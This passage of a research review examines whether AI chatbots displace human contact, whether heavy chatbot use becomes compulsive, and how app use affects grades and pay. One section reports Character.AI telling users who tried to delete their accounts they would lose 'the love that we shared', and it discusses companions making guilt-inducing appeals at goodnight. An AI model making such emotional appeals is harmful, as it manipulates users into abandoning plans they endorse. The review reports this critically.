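| Time spent working, from daily questionnaires | −0.05 SD | 0.576 |

The increase in in-person interactions would move someone at the median to about the 57th percentile. The average difference in time spent socialising was not statistically significant, but it grew significantly over the fortnight, as one would expect if people took a few days to change their habits. Mood and general well-being did not change significantly during the break or two weeks later.

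These results count against the idea that AI gives people more time for friends by speeding up their chores. If it did, giving up AI should have reduced their social contact. The two-week group didn't report working longer either, but many employees have fixed hours, and the researchers didn't measure how much work people got done.

The trial suggests that the break's benefit for loneliness was still present two weeks later, but doesn't show that it had grown. The later estimate was larger than the one during the break, but its plausible range, roughly 0.03 to 0.30 SD, includes the earlier estimate.

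### Help that would have come from other people

Zhao and colleagues explain their result by suggesting that the assistant displaces both time with other people and everyday help from them. Practical questions can lead to social contact. For example, a brother who is asked which washing machine to buy may also mention that he is free on Saturday.

At the end of the break, the researchers asked the two-week group how their social interactions had changed. About 42% of answers described an improvement, another 42% little or no change, and 9% worse or mixed interactions. Only 7.7% of answers (about 20 people, if everyone who finished the break answered) explicitly mentioned turning to people for something they would otherwise have sought from AI, such as asking relatives for recipes or brainstorming with colleagues. More answers (18.8%) described seeking out company in general, and 9.2% mentioned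 more free time or fewer distractions from devices.

The question was about how people's social lives had changed, not why, so some may have asked others for help without mentioning it. Given the answers, much of the benefit could still have come from spending less time on a screen, in which case giving up some other app might have worked as well.

The researchers also ran a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through an intermediate step. They looked at people's social lives one week into the break and their loneliness at the end:

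Indirect effect = effect of the break on socialising × link between socialising and later loneliness

Zhao and colleagues estimated that the break's indirect effect on loneliness through time spent socialising was −0.025 SD (plausible range −0.057 to −0.001). An effect of this size would result if, for example, the break raised socialising by 0.2 SD and each extra SD of socialising went with 0.125 SD less loneliness. For satisfaction with social interactions, the estimate was −0.054 SD (−0.104 to −0.010). These effects would be about a quarter and a half of the average fall in loneliness, respectively, but they come from separate models and probably overlap, so adding them would be a mistake.

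Random assignment determined who gave up AI but not who socialised more in the first week, so it supports only the first half of the formula. Someone who recovers from flu that week may see more friends and also feel less lonely for other reasons, which would make socialising look more important than it was. Zhao and colleagues call the analysis exploratory, and their explanation fits the data, but the analysis doesn't rule out others.

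An experiment on office work tested one part of the account more directly. Chow, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Induced Social Erosion*, asked 248 knowledge workers to imagine doing various tasks with or without AI. Participants then rated how much they would value, seek and use a colleague's feedback, on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Task | Change in help-seeking when using AI |
|---|---|
| Brainstorming | −0.41 points |
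| Checking a piece of work | −0.26 points |
| Getting reassurance about a judgement | −0.17 points (not significant) |
| Looking up information | −0.12 points (not significant) |

People's inclination to ask a colleague fell by an average of 0.24 points. One participant said they would still value a colleague's help but would "need it less". The inclination fell least for looking up information, the task for which people were already least inclined to ask a colleague. Brainstorming may matter more for relationships because people exchange opinions and learn how others think.

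People were also less inclined to ask for help when they imagined using AI privately than in a workspace that colleagues could see. The difference was 0.31 points, larger than the average effect of using AI at all. This may be because colleagues can respond to an exchange with AI that they can see.

Chow and colleagues measured what people said they would do in invented situations, which may differ from what they do when a deadline is near. The order of the scenarios wasn't fully random, because every participant started with one without AI. The researchers adjusted for this and found that it made little difference.

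Evidence from records of actual work is more mixed. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) studied 7,137 workers at 66 large firms. Randomly selected workers got six months of access to Microsoft's Copilot, an assistant built into its email, document and meeting software. Access reduced time spent on email by 1.3 hours a week. For people who used Copilot in more than half of the weeks because they had been given access, the reduction was 3.6 hours, or 31%. Time in meetings did not change significantly.

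Email time can fall because people exchange fewer messages or because they handle the same messages faster, so the result doesn't show a loss of contact. Meetings are also hard for one person to avoid. Informal contact, such as asking a nearby colleague how to word something, is probably most at risk, and software doesn't record it. Dillon and colleagues ran their experiment in 2023 and 2024, when the typical participant had few close colleagues with Copilot and assistants could do much less than they can now.

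### Long-standing users and heavy users

Zhao and colleagues found that when people gave up ChatGPT, their loneliness fell by about the same amount however much they had reported using it each day (p = 0.965). If heavy use were the problem, the heaviest daily users should have benefited most. The fall was larger, however, among people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer (p = 0.021).

The published figures imply a fall in loneliness of about 0.21 SD for someone whose account was one SD older than average, and almost no change for someone whose account was one SD newer. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an assistant gradually becomes part of people's routines. A person who has asked ChatGPT for cooking advice for three years may have stopped thinking of their mother as someone to ask, even if each question takes only a minute.

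Time spent with an assistant may be a poor measure of how much human contact it displaces. Someone who works with it on a spreadsheet for two hours may replace no conversations, while someone who asks it ten quick questions may replace several. If so, the concern about displacement applies to many moderate users, and a daily time limit would do little to address it. *Living with AI Companions* found that more intense users of Character.AI spent less time with people in person, but those users wanted company from the product, and the study did not randomly assign how much they used it.

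The trial is weak evidence that daily time doesn't matter, though. Everyone in it used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, so there were no light users to compare with. Participants also estimated their own daily use, and errors in those estimates would tend to hide a real relationship. Even if the self-reports are accurate, the plausible range is about 0.09 SD in either direction for each extra SD of daily use, which is nearly as large as the average effect of the break.

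The finding about account age also has a weakness, because people were not randomly assigned a sign-up date. Early users of ChatGPT may be more likely to work from home or in technology, for instance, and a break could affect them differently for that reason. The trial therefore weakens the claim that hours of use are what matters, but it does not show that years of use matter instead.

### How firm the result is

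Participants reported their own loneliness and social contact, and those who had just spent two weeks without ChatGPT may have expected to become more sociable and answered accordingly. The comparison group's one-day break only partly addressed this, because repeated questions about loneliness and friends would have made the study's purpose much easier to guess. But the two-week group didn't report better moods, as they probably would have if they were simply trying to report a benefit.

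The data on later AI use are a reason for caution about self-reports. Two weeks after the break, the two-week group reported considerably less AI use than the other group, including 0.43 SD less time spent. But among the 326 people who shared their ChatGPT records, the groups did not differ significantly in messages sent, sessions or time spent. The records are too variable to rule out a real reduction, but they don't confirm the self-reports. No comparable records exist for how many friends participants saw.

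Chance is another possible explanation. The main result, for loneliness, has a p-value of 0.028. The researchers had also registered a separate prediction about mood, which did not improve. A simple correction for testing both outcomes would raise the p-value to 0.056, just over the usual threshold of 0.05. Zhao and colleagues had also registered a plan to compare only the first survey with the one at the end of the break, but they used all five surveys instead, which is a reasonable way to gain precision. They report that the planned comparison gave results similar in size and direction, but those results may not have been statistically significant.

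The trial may also exaggerate the effect. Dolan notes that the researchers had planned for a difference of at least 0.30 SD, three times what they found. Repeated surveys made the estimate more precise than a single survey would have, but it still had to reach about 0.09 SD to be statistically significant. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, any significant result from a trial like this would overestimate it.

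Many participants also dropped out. At the end of the main study, 86% of the two-week group and 74% of the one-day group remained, perhaps because the two-week group was offered $80 and the one-day group $5.71. Only 442 of the original 625 people (71%) answered the survey two weeks later. The true effect at that point would be zero if the people missing from the one-day group were about half an SD less lonely than those who stayed, while the people missing from the two-week group were no different from those who stayed. A gap that large seems unlikely, and Zhao and colleagues got similar results for the end of the break when they adjusted for dropout, but a smaller gap could account for part of the effect.

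OpenAI's grant paid the participants, but the company had no role in the design or analysis, and the result reflects poorly on its product. The French experiment partly supports the finding, since people who took up daily AI conversations became lonelier and people who gave up AI became less lonely. However, the French participants talked about personal matters, whereas most of the Americans had used ChatGPT for practical tasks.

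### What a replication would need

A replication would need more people. If each participant provided as much information as in the original trial, about 1,000 would give an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.10 SD. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would take about 4,000, a third of the number in the French experiment. The researchers would also need to preregister loneliness as the single main outcome and follow the registered analysis.

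Self-reports would remain a problem even with more participants. With consent, researchers could instead count calls and messages from participants' phones, or ask a partner or colleague how often the participant had approached them. An employer could randomly delay some teams' access to a new assistant and compare how often people consulted one another in teams with and without it, though many workers would have another assistant at home.

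The comparison group matters as much as the measures. A third group could give up something equally time-consuming and also useful, such as a video or shopping app. If that group also became less lonely, the benefit would come from breaking a habit or spending less time on a screen, rather than from giving up AI in particular. Paying every group the same would reduce the difference in dropout between groups, and offering some people more than $40 a week would bring in those most reluctant to stop.

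Even a well-designed trial of this kind would show only what happens when one person stops using an assistant while everyone around them continues. A worker who gives up ChatGPT can still ask a colleague for ideas, but the colleague may suggest asking ChatGPT. If assistants have made a whole office less used to asking for and giving help, one person's two weeks without an assistant may restore only part of the lost contact. Researchers would have to assign entire teams to stop using assistants to find out how much.

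## When does heavy use become compulsive?

Heavy use becomes compulsive when people keep using a product more than they want to, regardless of how many hours they spend on it. Self-control problems account for about a third of social media use, according to a 2020 experiment. Some chatbot users also struggle to stop, but most of the research on them relies on questionnaires and forum posts, which can't show how common the problem is.

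### Long hours and loss of control

The number of hours someone spends on a chatbot doesn't by itself show whether their use is compulsive. Two people might each spend three hours a day on Character.AI. One is writing an interactive novel, stops when dinner is ready and would gladly do the same next year. The other has resolved every night for a month to be asleep by midnight and is still typing at 3 a.m.

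Researchers look instead for signs of lost control and harm. A common checklist, by the psychologist Mark Griffiths, has six components. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, looked for symptoms like these in 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Of these entries, 197 mentioned at least one symptom. The table gives a chatbot example of each component, taken from the Reddit entries except in the case of tolerance:

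| Component | Meaning | Example | Share of the 197 entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salience | The activity dominates a person's thoughts | A user keeps thinking about how to continue the countless stories they have started | 55% |
| Mood change | The activity gives a thrill or relief | A user forgets all their worries while role-playing the lives of people they admire | 14% |
| Tolerance | The person needs more of it for the same effect | Half an hour of role play used to be enough to unwind, and now it takes three (invented) | no category |
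| Withdrawal | The person feels bad without it | Doing anything other than chatting makes a user's chest hurt | 19% |
| Conflict | It interferes with other parts of life | Writing prompts all day cuts into a user's schoolwork | 32% |
| Relapse | Attempts to cut down fail | A user repeatedly deletes their ChatGPT account but can't stop using it | 23% |

Some of these components are better evidence of a problem than others. A novelist who thinks about her characters all day and feels better after writing would show salience and mood change, but nobody would call her ill. Conflict and relapse are more serious because the person is losing something or failing at their own goal. Both were less common than salience, even among people who said online that they were addicted.

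Withdrawal is hard to identify when the product is a companion. Boles (2026), in *Chatbot attachment issues*, reports that some users grieve when an update changes their companion app's personality. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief* (2026), a review of such losses, includes a study of a Replika forum where users described feeling they had lost a lifeline. This distress could be a craving for the activity, as in withdrawal, or grief for a particular companion. An editorial, *When Artificial Intelligence Becomes Irreplaceable* (2026), notes that an equally capable assistant may not feel like the same companion. Craving would be the better explanation if a replacement relieved the distress. Otherwise, the person would seem to be mourning a relationship, which is painful but not in itself a sign of addiction.

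### Why people break their own plans

Economists define addiction by two things they can measure, habit formation and self-control problems. Habit formation means that using a product today makes a person want it more later. A self-control problem means that a person plans to use it less but doesn't follow through. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) explains that the two reinforce each other because poor self-control raises use today and habit formation keeps it higher next week.

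A standard explanation for broken plans is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to whatever happens now. Suppose an evening of scrolling brings 10 units of pleasure at the time and costs 12 units the next day in tiredness and unfinished work. The person gives all future costs and benefits a weight of 0.7:

| Time of decision | Pleasure of scrolling | Cost of scrolling | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
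| The day before | 10 × 0.7 = 7 | 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 | Don't scroll |
| That evening | 10 | 12 × 0.7 = 8.4 | Scroll |

The person has learned nothing new between the two decisions. By the second, the pleasure is immediate and counts in full, while the downsides are still in the future.

If the same evening brought 13 units of pleasure, the person would choose to scroll both the day before (9.1 against 8.4) and that evening (13 against 8.4). They would spend just as long on their phone but have no self-control problem. With these costs and weights, the person abandons their plan only when the pleasure is between 8.4 and 12.

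Habit formation can push someone into that range. A person who gets 8 units of pleasure from scrolling does not scroll, because 8 is less than 8.4. If they get used to scrolling during a week in bed with flu and the pleasure rises to 9, they will start scrolling every evening despite planning each day not to. Habits are not harmful in themselves, since people also form habits of running or practising the piano.

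The example also explains why someone would pay to have their own phone locked. The day before, the person values avoiding the evening's scrolling at 1.4 units (8.4 − 7), so a lock is worth up to that much to them. But someone who wrongly expects to keep to the plan sees no need for a lock and would pay nothing. Demand for locks therefore reveals only the self-control problems people know they have.

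### How much social media use comes from self-control problems

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song tested both parts of this account in 2020, in an experiment separate from the trial in which people gave up Facebook or Instagram. They recruited about 2,000 American adults through Facebook ads. Participants installed an Android app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers counted all of these as social media.

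To test for habit formation, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 39%, or 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, it still used the apps 12 minutes a day (about 8%) less than the control group. Cutting down had evidently made it easier to keep use low, as we would expect if use is partly a habit.

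To test for self-control problems, the researchers let randomly chosen participants set a daily time limit for each app, which took effect the next day. 89% of them used this tool without being paid to, and the group's app use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. Participants were willing to pay an average of $4.20 to keep the tool for another three weeks. People who always stuck to their plans would have had little reason to pay for it.

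The researchers then combined these results in a model of how people decide to use social media. They estimated that with perfect self-control, people would use it 31% less, or 48 minutes a day less, which is more than twice the reduction from the limit tool. The original paper, *Digital Addiction* (2022), offers a likely reason for the difference. People are only partly aware of their self-control problems, so they may set limits that are too generous.

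The 31% is a share of time, not the share of users who are addicted. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The average harm was modest. People paid to cut down reported well-being 0.09 SD higher, mainly because they could concentrate better, while their happiness, anxiety and depression did not change significantly. Allcott and colleagues estimated that poor self-control cost roughly $4.62 per person over three weeks.

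Their June 2026 update keeps the 31% estimate, still based on data from 2020, but adds several cautions. The experiment took place early in the pandemic, when people were spending more time on screens, though participants' feelings about their phone use had been similar in 2019. Short videos have since become much more common. The average participant was 34 and none was under 18, so the results may not apply to teenagers. The sample did not represent American adults as a whole, but weighting it to match them raised the estimate. The researchers also guided participants through setting their limits, and a tool hidden in a phone's settings would probably have achieved less.

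A comparable estimate for chatbots would require both parts of the experiment. Zhao and colleagues' trial of a two-week break from AI resembled the first part. Participants reported using AI less afterwards, but usage records didn't confirm this, so the trial is weak evidence of habit formation. It also didn't offer people a way to limit their own use, which might have shown whether they wanted to use ChatGPT less.

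Another approach is to compare AI with money. *Is generative artificial intelligence becoming addictive?* reports that, under certain conditions, AI tools had a higher "relative reinforcing value" than cash for young adults in Bogotá. This measure roughly reflects how hard people will work for one reward compared with another. But a student with an essay due may work hard for access to ChatGPT and have no wish to use it less. Neither study separates wanting to use AI from being unable to resist it, so neither provides a chatbot equivalent of the 31%.

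### Emotional use and later problems

Most studies of problematic chatbot use survey people about their symptoms once. In *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) surveyed 114 American adults twice. In August 2024, at the end of an experiment on AI, participants rated four kinds of reasons for using AI: practical help, entertainment, company and escape from their problems. In August 2025, they rated ten statements about problematic use, such as becoming fully absorbed in conversations with AI.

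People who reported stronger reasons of any kind for using AI in 2024 had higher problematic-use scores in 2025. Those who had used AI at all for escape scored about half a point higher on the five-point scale than those who hadn't, and the difference was similar for using it for company.

Problematic use was more closely correlated with using AI to manage feelings or overcome difficulties (0.69) than with how often people used it (0.44). Even among people with practical reasons for using AI, emotional use accounted for almost all of the link to later problems. Suh and colleagues think the warning sign may be a drift towards emotional purposes. For example, someone might start by asking for help with job applications and later turn to the chatbot after every rejection.

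The questionnaires may explain part of this result. The problematic-use scale is based on one that covers turning to ChatGPT to relieve helplessness or anxiety. That is close to using it to manage feelings, so the two measures would overlap even if emotional use did no harm. The researchers also dropped two statements from the original scale, about distress without access and failed attempts to cut down, because another questionnaire in the survey covered similar ground. These are among the clearest signs of compulsion, so someone could score high by being absorbed and neglecting other things without having tried to stop.

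Few participants had a serious problem. The average score was 1.62 out of 5. Seven people (6%) scored above the midpoint, and nobody averaged 4 or more. The 35 people from the original experiment who did not return were younger, more impulsive and more likely to have a mental health condition, so the study may have missed some of those most at risk. It also measured problematic use only at the end, so it can't show whether anyone's problems had grown since 2024.

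The original experiment tested causation by assigning 89 people to use AI for social and emotional purposes for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, while 60 others carried on as usual. A year later, the two groups did not differ significantly in problematic use. Only 69 and 45 people remained by then, so the comparison could reliably detect only a difference of about half a standard deviation or more. The four-week trial by MIT and OpenAI likewise found no significant effect on problematic use from assigning people to personal conversations. Both trials suggest that a few minutes of emotional use a day does not make the typical adult lose control of their use. They are less informative about people who seek out such conversations in desperation.

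### Role play, companionship and rabbit holes

The Reddit entries collected by Shen and colleagues describe people with more severe problems. The researchers sorted most of them into three patterns.

Role play was the most common, with 125 entries. These users became immersed in fictional worlds and often preferred them to their own lives. One started by playing a character of their own and eventually lost interest in everything except the chatbots. Some had a history of maladaptive daydreaming, which is fantasising so much that it interferes with daily life, and found that a chatbot made their daydreams more vivid. They often mentioned being able to customise characters and plots.

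Another 86 entries were about companionship. These users treated the chatbot as a friend, partner or therapist, and many said they were lonely. The role of validation is clearest in this pattern. One person with low self-esteem described getting hooked on compliments available around the clock.

In the third pattern, with only 13 entries, people asked one question after another and told themselves they were being productive. One user said AI search tools had damaged their attention span more than Instagram or YouTube had. Such a person may have no emotional bond with the chatbot and may not want its approval, so a less flattering assistant would probably not help much.

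According to Shen and colleagues, the patterns share the "AI genie" phenomenon, in which users can get almost exactly what they want with very little effort. A television series ends and a friend goes to bed, but a chatbot can always continue the story or answer another question.

The patterns also seem to differ in what helps people stop. Of 28 entries about simply trying to break the habit, for example by deleting the app, 13 called it helpful and 15 unhelpful. Role players did better with substitutes such as drawing, gaming or writing stories without AI, which helped in 18 of 19 entries. Spending more time with people helped in all four companionship entries that mentioned it, but in none of the three role-play entries. These numbers are tiny, and people whose methods worked may be more likely to post about them.

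The study can't show how common any of this is, because the researchers searched for words such as "addiction" and "hooked" and kept only entries by people who said they had a problem. OpenAI's estimate of how many users are emotionally attached to ChatGPT doesn't measure this either. A person can be attached to a chatbot without losing control of their use, and can compulsively ask it question after question without being attached.

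### Features that make it harder to stop

Some features remove points where people might otherwise stop. Unlike a newspaper, a feed with infinite scroll has no last page, and autoplay starts the next video before the viewer has decided to watch it. Chatbots wait for the user to type, but they answer immediately and never run out of topics. Shen and colleagues also mention apps that let users hold several conversations at once, so a role player who tires of one story can start another with a different version of the same character.

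Earlier research they cite also points to notifications, agreeable replies and replies that vary unpredictably. A user disappointed by one answer may get a better one by asking again, which gives them a reason to keep trying, like a gambler at a slot machine.

Other features appeal to users' emotions when they try to leave. Character.AI warned users who wanted to delete their accounts that they would lose "the love that we shared" and the memories they had together. One Reddit user called this manipulative and worried that it would make children change their minds. Eleven entries in the study mentioned emotional manipulation through humanlike design.

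Present bias helps explain why such an appeal could work. Suppose deleting the account takes 5 units of effort now and brings 10 units of benefit later, and the person gives anything in the future 0.7 times the weight of the present. The benefit counts for 7, which is more than the effort, so the person deletes the account. If the message adds 3 units of guilt, the effort and guilt total 8, and the person keeps the account. But if they had decided the day before, knowing about the message, they would have chosen to delete it, because the effort and guilt would also have been in the future and counted for only 5.6. The message therefore leads the person to abandon a plan they would still endorse when deciding in advance.

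A companion could make a similar appeal at the end of any conversation, such as telling a user who says goodnight that it will be lonely without them. Each appeal might keep the user for only a few minutes, but they would face one every night. Reddit complaints show that some people notice and dislike such appeals, but not how many people stay because of them. To measure that, researchers would need to show some users an emotional message and others a plain one, then compare how many leave.

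A feature can keep people longer without being addictive. Allcott and colleagues' test is whether people would choose in advance to have it. Better memory might lengthen conversations by making them more useful, and most users would presumably want to keep it, but few would ask for a message that makes them feel guilty about leaving. The researchers say this distinction needs more study, and it already matters in court. In March 2026, in the first of thousands of social media addiction cases to reach trial, jurors in Los Angeles decided that Meta and Google had designed their platforms negligently and awarded $6 million in damages.

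### Is it addiction?

Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), in *People are not becoming “AIholic”*, argue against the label "ChatGPT addiction". They count at least four questionnaires for it, all modelled on the criteria for substance use disorders, and warn that researchers have repeatedly treated everyday behaviour as illness when a new technology spread quickly. An accountant who uses spreadsheets all day, thinks about them on the train home and becomes anxious when the software crashes would also show several "symptoms" of addiction, but only because the job requires spreadsheets.

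*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (Milton, Ajmani and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly. Of these, 74 considered themselves dependent on AI. Yet on average, even they disagreed with the statements in existing dependence questionnaires, such as being unable to bear losing access. They mostly used "dependent" to mean that they asked AI first about everything and let it do tasks they used to do themselves. Only five reported using chatbots for company or similar reasons.

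The people who felt dependent on chatbots used them several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but their sessions were not significantly longer, so a rule that flags long sessions would miss many of them. Of 15 design features, validation was the only one whose reported influence clearly differed between the groups. People who felt dependent said it somewhat increased their use, while the others said it had almost no effect. This is consistent with validation bringing people back, though people may not know why they return.

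These results could mean that the questionnaires are wrongly designed around gambling-like symptoms and don't measure a different kind of harm, such as losing confidence in one's own decisions. They could also mean that young people use "dependent" loosely, as someone might say they depend on their car. Either way, describing oneself as dependent is not enough for a diagnosis.

A review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* concluded that 12 studies of people's bonds with chatbots and robots do not establish either behavioural addiction or true psychological attachment. Dolan (2026), in *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI*, explains that a person who is attached wants to stay close to the other, turns to them in distress, draws on them for the confidence to explore and suffers when separated. One of the 12 studies found that 90% of student Replika users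 felt moderate to high support from the app, which is evidence of comfort but not of attachment in this sense, let alone addiction.

The review gives good reason to doubt confident claims about addiction, but it is weaker evidence that no such addiction exists. It covered work from 2010 to 2025, so it could not include the studies by Shen and colleagues and by Suh and colleagues. Some of its 12 studies were about robots, whose users may have little in common with people who role-play on their phones late into the night. The reviewers had also lost the records of their original search and did not claim to have found every relevant study.

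*Addicted, attached, or just delegating?* (Dagnino, Fante and colleagues, 2026), a larger review of 37 studies of problematic AI use, found that researchers often used "dependence", "addiction" and "overreliance" interchangeably. One study of problematic use was actually about plagiarism and cheating. Nearly all the studies relied on surveys, mostly at a single point in time, and more than half involved university or college students. The studies of compulsive use consistently linked it to depression and loneliness, but surveying people only once can't show which came first. These studies also suggested that younger people are at greater risk, whereas older participants had higher scores in the follow-up by Suh and colleagues.

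Other researchers think addiction is the right framework. Shen and colleagues argue that conflict, relapse and the other symptoms in their data match established definitions of addiction, and that leaving real problems undiagnosed also hurts people. *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk* (2026) treats conversational AI as a possible setting for behavioural addiction, and suggests that vulnerable users may find it unusually compelling because it is easy to talk to and seems to understand them. Vasiliu (2026) takes a middle position in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, reviewing possible causes of compulsive chatbot use without proposing a formal diagnosis.

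The two sides disagree less about individual cases than about the label. Both would agree that someone who has deleted an app five times and keeps reinstalling it has a problem, and "compulsive use" describes it accurately. "Addiction" also implies that such cases form a recognisable disorder with a typical course, which the existing studies can't establish.

### What would justify a diagnosis

Gaming disorder offers a benchmark because the World Health Organization recognises it. A diagnosis requires impaired control over gaming, growing priority for gaming over other activities and continued gaming despite harm, usually over 12 months. Social media addiction is not a recognised diagnosis in the main American psychiatric manual, even though researchers have studied social media far more than chatbots.

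To meet a similar standard, researchers would need to follow heavy chatbot users for at least a year, including people who are content with their use. Clinicians who didn't know how much each person used the product would interview them and judge whether their use had damaged their work, health or relationships. Usage records could confirm whether people who said they had tried to cut down had done so and then relapsed. A limit-setting tool like the one in the 2020 experiment would test impaired control without relying on self-report, because users who keep overriding their own limits are showing it directly.

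Researchers would also have to show that the chatbot is central to the problem. Some of the role players on Reddit had struggled with excessive daydreaming for years, and some of those who used chatbots for sexual content had been hooked on pornography. Depression could also explain why someone stops seeing friends and talks to a chatbot all night. If treating the depression ended the compulsive use, or if people who quit the chatbot became just as absorbed in something else, a separate diagnosis for chatbots would add little. A separate diagnosis would be more useful if it helped doctors predict who will relapse or which treatment will help more accurately than they already can from a diagnosis of depression or gaming disorder.

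## Does heavy use cost people grades, work or pay?

Heavy use of phone apps lowered the grades and starting pay of students at a Chinese university by fairly small amounts. Chatbots raise a concern besides lost time, because people who let AI do their work often perform worse when they have to work without it. However, some AI tools designed for teaching have raised exam scores. The chatbot experiments did not measure later earnings.

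These losses can occur even when use isn't compulsive, since games a student happily plays every evening still take time from studying.

### Phone records, grades and first salaries

*Digital Distractions with Peer Influence* (Barwick, Chen and colleagues, 2026) linked the phone records of 6,430 students with their grades and, for 2,812 graduates who had found jobs, their first salaries. The students entered a mid-ranking university in southern China between 2018 and 2020. They spent an average of 93 hours a month on phone apps, including 33 on social media, 22 on videos and 12 on games.

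A student who finds accounting dull may both study less and play more, so Barwick and colleagues compared each student's grades with the same student's grades in other semesters, which removes lasting differences such as ability. A student can also lose interest halfway through a degree, so the researchers looked for changes in phone use that came from outside the university. They used three sources of variation:

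- **Random roommates.** Friends often have similar habits because they chose each other. This university assigned students to shared rooms by chance, so a student with heavy gamers for roommates had not picked them.
- **A gaming rule for minors.** In late 2019, China banned under-18s from online games between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. and limited them to 90 minutes on weekdays. Only 8% of the students were young enough for the rule to apply to them, but the average student had four underage friends from before university. Students with more of these friends cut their gaming more, presumably because they had fewer people to play with.
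- **A hit game.** *Yuanshen*, known in English as *Genshin Impact*, came out in September 2020. It increased gaming most among students who had already been heavy users before university.

The gaming rule and the hit game pushed phone use in opposite directions, on dates that had nothing to do with anyone's coursework. The calculation is roughly:

Effect of app use on grades = change in grades after the event ÷ change in app use after the event

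Suppose the rule cut app use by 10% more among students with many underage friends than among students with none, and raised their grades by 0.06 points more. A 10% cut in use would then raise grades by 0.06 points. The actual analysis combined both events and estimated the effects of students' own use and their roommates' use together.

| Outcome | One SD more use by the student | One SD more use by roommates |
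|---|---|---|
| Student's own app use | | +5.8% |
| Grades in required courses | −0.72 points (36.2% of an SD) | −0.45 points (22.7% of an SD) |
| Physical education grade | −2.74 points | no significant direct effect |
| Starting pay | −2.3% | −1.0% |

Grades varied little among students in the same year and subject, with a standard deviation of about two points on a 100-point scale, so a drop of 36.2% of a standard deviation is only 0.72 points. That would still move a student from the middle of the group to about 36th from the bottom out of 100. The loss in pay is about 124 yuan ($17) a month, with a plausible range of roughly 1% to 4% of salary.

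One SD of app use is also a very large increase, about 3.6 hours a day on top of an average of 3.1. Barwick and colleagues calculated its effect as if each added hour did as much harm as the first hour above the average. But their model uses the logarithm of hours, so each further hour matters less. In that model, a one-SD increase from the average, from 93 to 201 hours a month, lowers grades by about 0.47 points (24% of an SD) and pay by 1.5%. The published figures are therefore probably too high for a student who added that much time.

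The evidence on grades is stronger than the evidence on pay. Each graduate has only one first salary, so the researchers couldn't compare the same person's pay at different levels of use. They adjusted instead for entrance exam scores, family wealth, app use before university and an estimate of ability drawn from the grade data. Both results also assume that the two events affected students only through phone use. If *Yuanshen* also kept students at their computers, the phone records would miss those hours, and the researchers would have attributed harm from computer use to phone use.

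### How the time was lost

Phone location data show that after *Yuanshen* came out, the average student arrived at the study halls 18 minutes later and went back to the dormitory 23 minutes earlier, spending about 41 minutes less in the study halls each day. The published estimates also imply that lateness for required classes rose by 4 or 5 percentage points, from an average of 25%, and absence by about 5 points, from an average of 9%. The gaming rule increased study time and reduced absence.

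The evidence on sleep is weaker. Students slept about 30 minutes less for each standard deviation increase in night-time phone use. But Barwick and colleagues did not measure sleep directly. They assumed students were asleep once their phone use dropped to almost nothing. By definition, then, using a phone at midnight delays the recorded bedtime, and a student who lies awake with the phone off counts as asleep. The sleep data also come from 2023 and 2024, after the period the grade data cover.

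Roommates' app use seems to lower a student's grades mainly by disturbing the student. Use also spreads between roommates, more clearly for games than for apps in general, but a 5.8% rise in a student's own use would lower their grades by only about 0.04 points, less than a tenth of the total effect of roommates' use. Students at this university did most of their private study in their rooms, where a roommate's game is hard to ignore. Roommates' use did not directly affect physical education grades, as one would expect if noise during study is the problem.

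Lower grades explain only about a third of the effect of gaming on pay. In a survey that 24% of students answered, heavier app users had applied for fewer jobs and were less likely to have earned a professional certificate. They were also more likely to recognise that games can be addictive, which suggests warning them about addiction would achieve little.

The grade data end in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so the study is evidence about games, videos and social media, including feeds. The two events mainly changed gaming, but Barwick and colleagues report that social media had a comparable effect.

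### Video games and young men's working hours

In *Leisure Luxuries and the Labor Supply of Young Men*, the economists Aguiar, Bils and colleagues (2021) asked whether better digital entertainment leads people to work less. They used time diaries of American men aged 21 to 30, whose working hours had fallen more since 2004 than those of older men or of women. These young men had also shifted their free time towards video games and other recreational computer use.

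Men who lose their jobs have more time to play, so a rise in gaming doesn't show that games drew anyone away from work. Aguiar and colleagues tried to separate these two effects with their "leisure Engel curves", which describe how people divide up extra free time. Suppose that in the diaries, young men's gaming rises by 2% when their free time rises by 1%. If their free time then grows by 5%, gaming should grow by 10%. If gaming grows by 50% instead, the economists attribute the other 40 percentage points to better or cheaper games. They then estimate how much this more enjoyable free time would reduce the hours a man wants to work.

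In the 2017 working-paper version, Aguiar and colleagues estimated that improvements in gaming and recreational computing since 2004 would reduce young men's working hours by 1.5% to 3.0%, or 36 to 72 minutes of a 40-hour week. This reduction would account for 38% to 79% of the difference between the declines in younger and older men's hours.

The weak point is treating unexplained gaming as a sign of better games. Gaming could also grow because more of a man's friends play, or because a man without a wage can't afford to go out. In the second case, lost work would be causing the gaming. The fall in hours is also a prediction from a model, since no experiment randomly gave some men better games and measured whether they worked less. In its summary, *Declining Work Hours and the Rise in Young Men's Gaming* (2017), the National Bureau of Economic Research, which published the working paper,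 wrote only that games "may be contributing" to the decline.

Even if the estimate is right, lower earnings don't necessarily leave these men worse off. Someone who gives up an hour's pay for an hour of a game he enjoys may have made a good trade, but not if he had planned to work and couldn't stop playing, or if a thin employment record hurts him more at 40 than he expected at 25. The diaries don't show which of these happened. The Chinese study comes closer to measuring harm that students may not have intended, because it followed them into their first jobs.

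### Chatbots can cost time or practice

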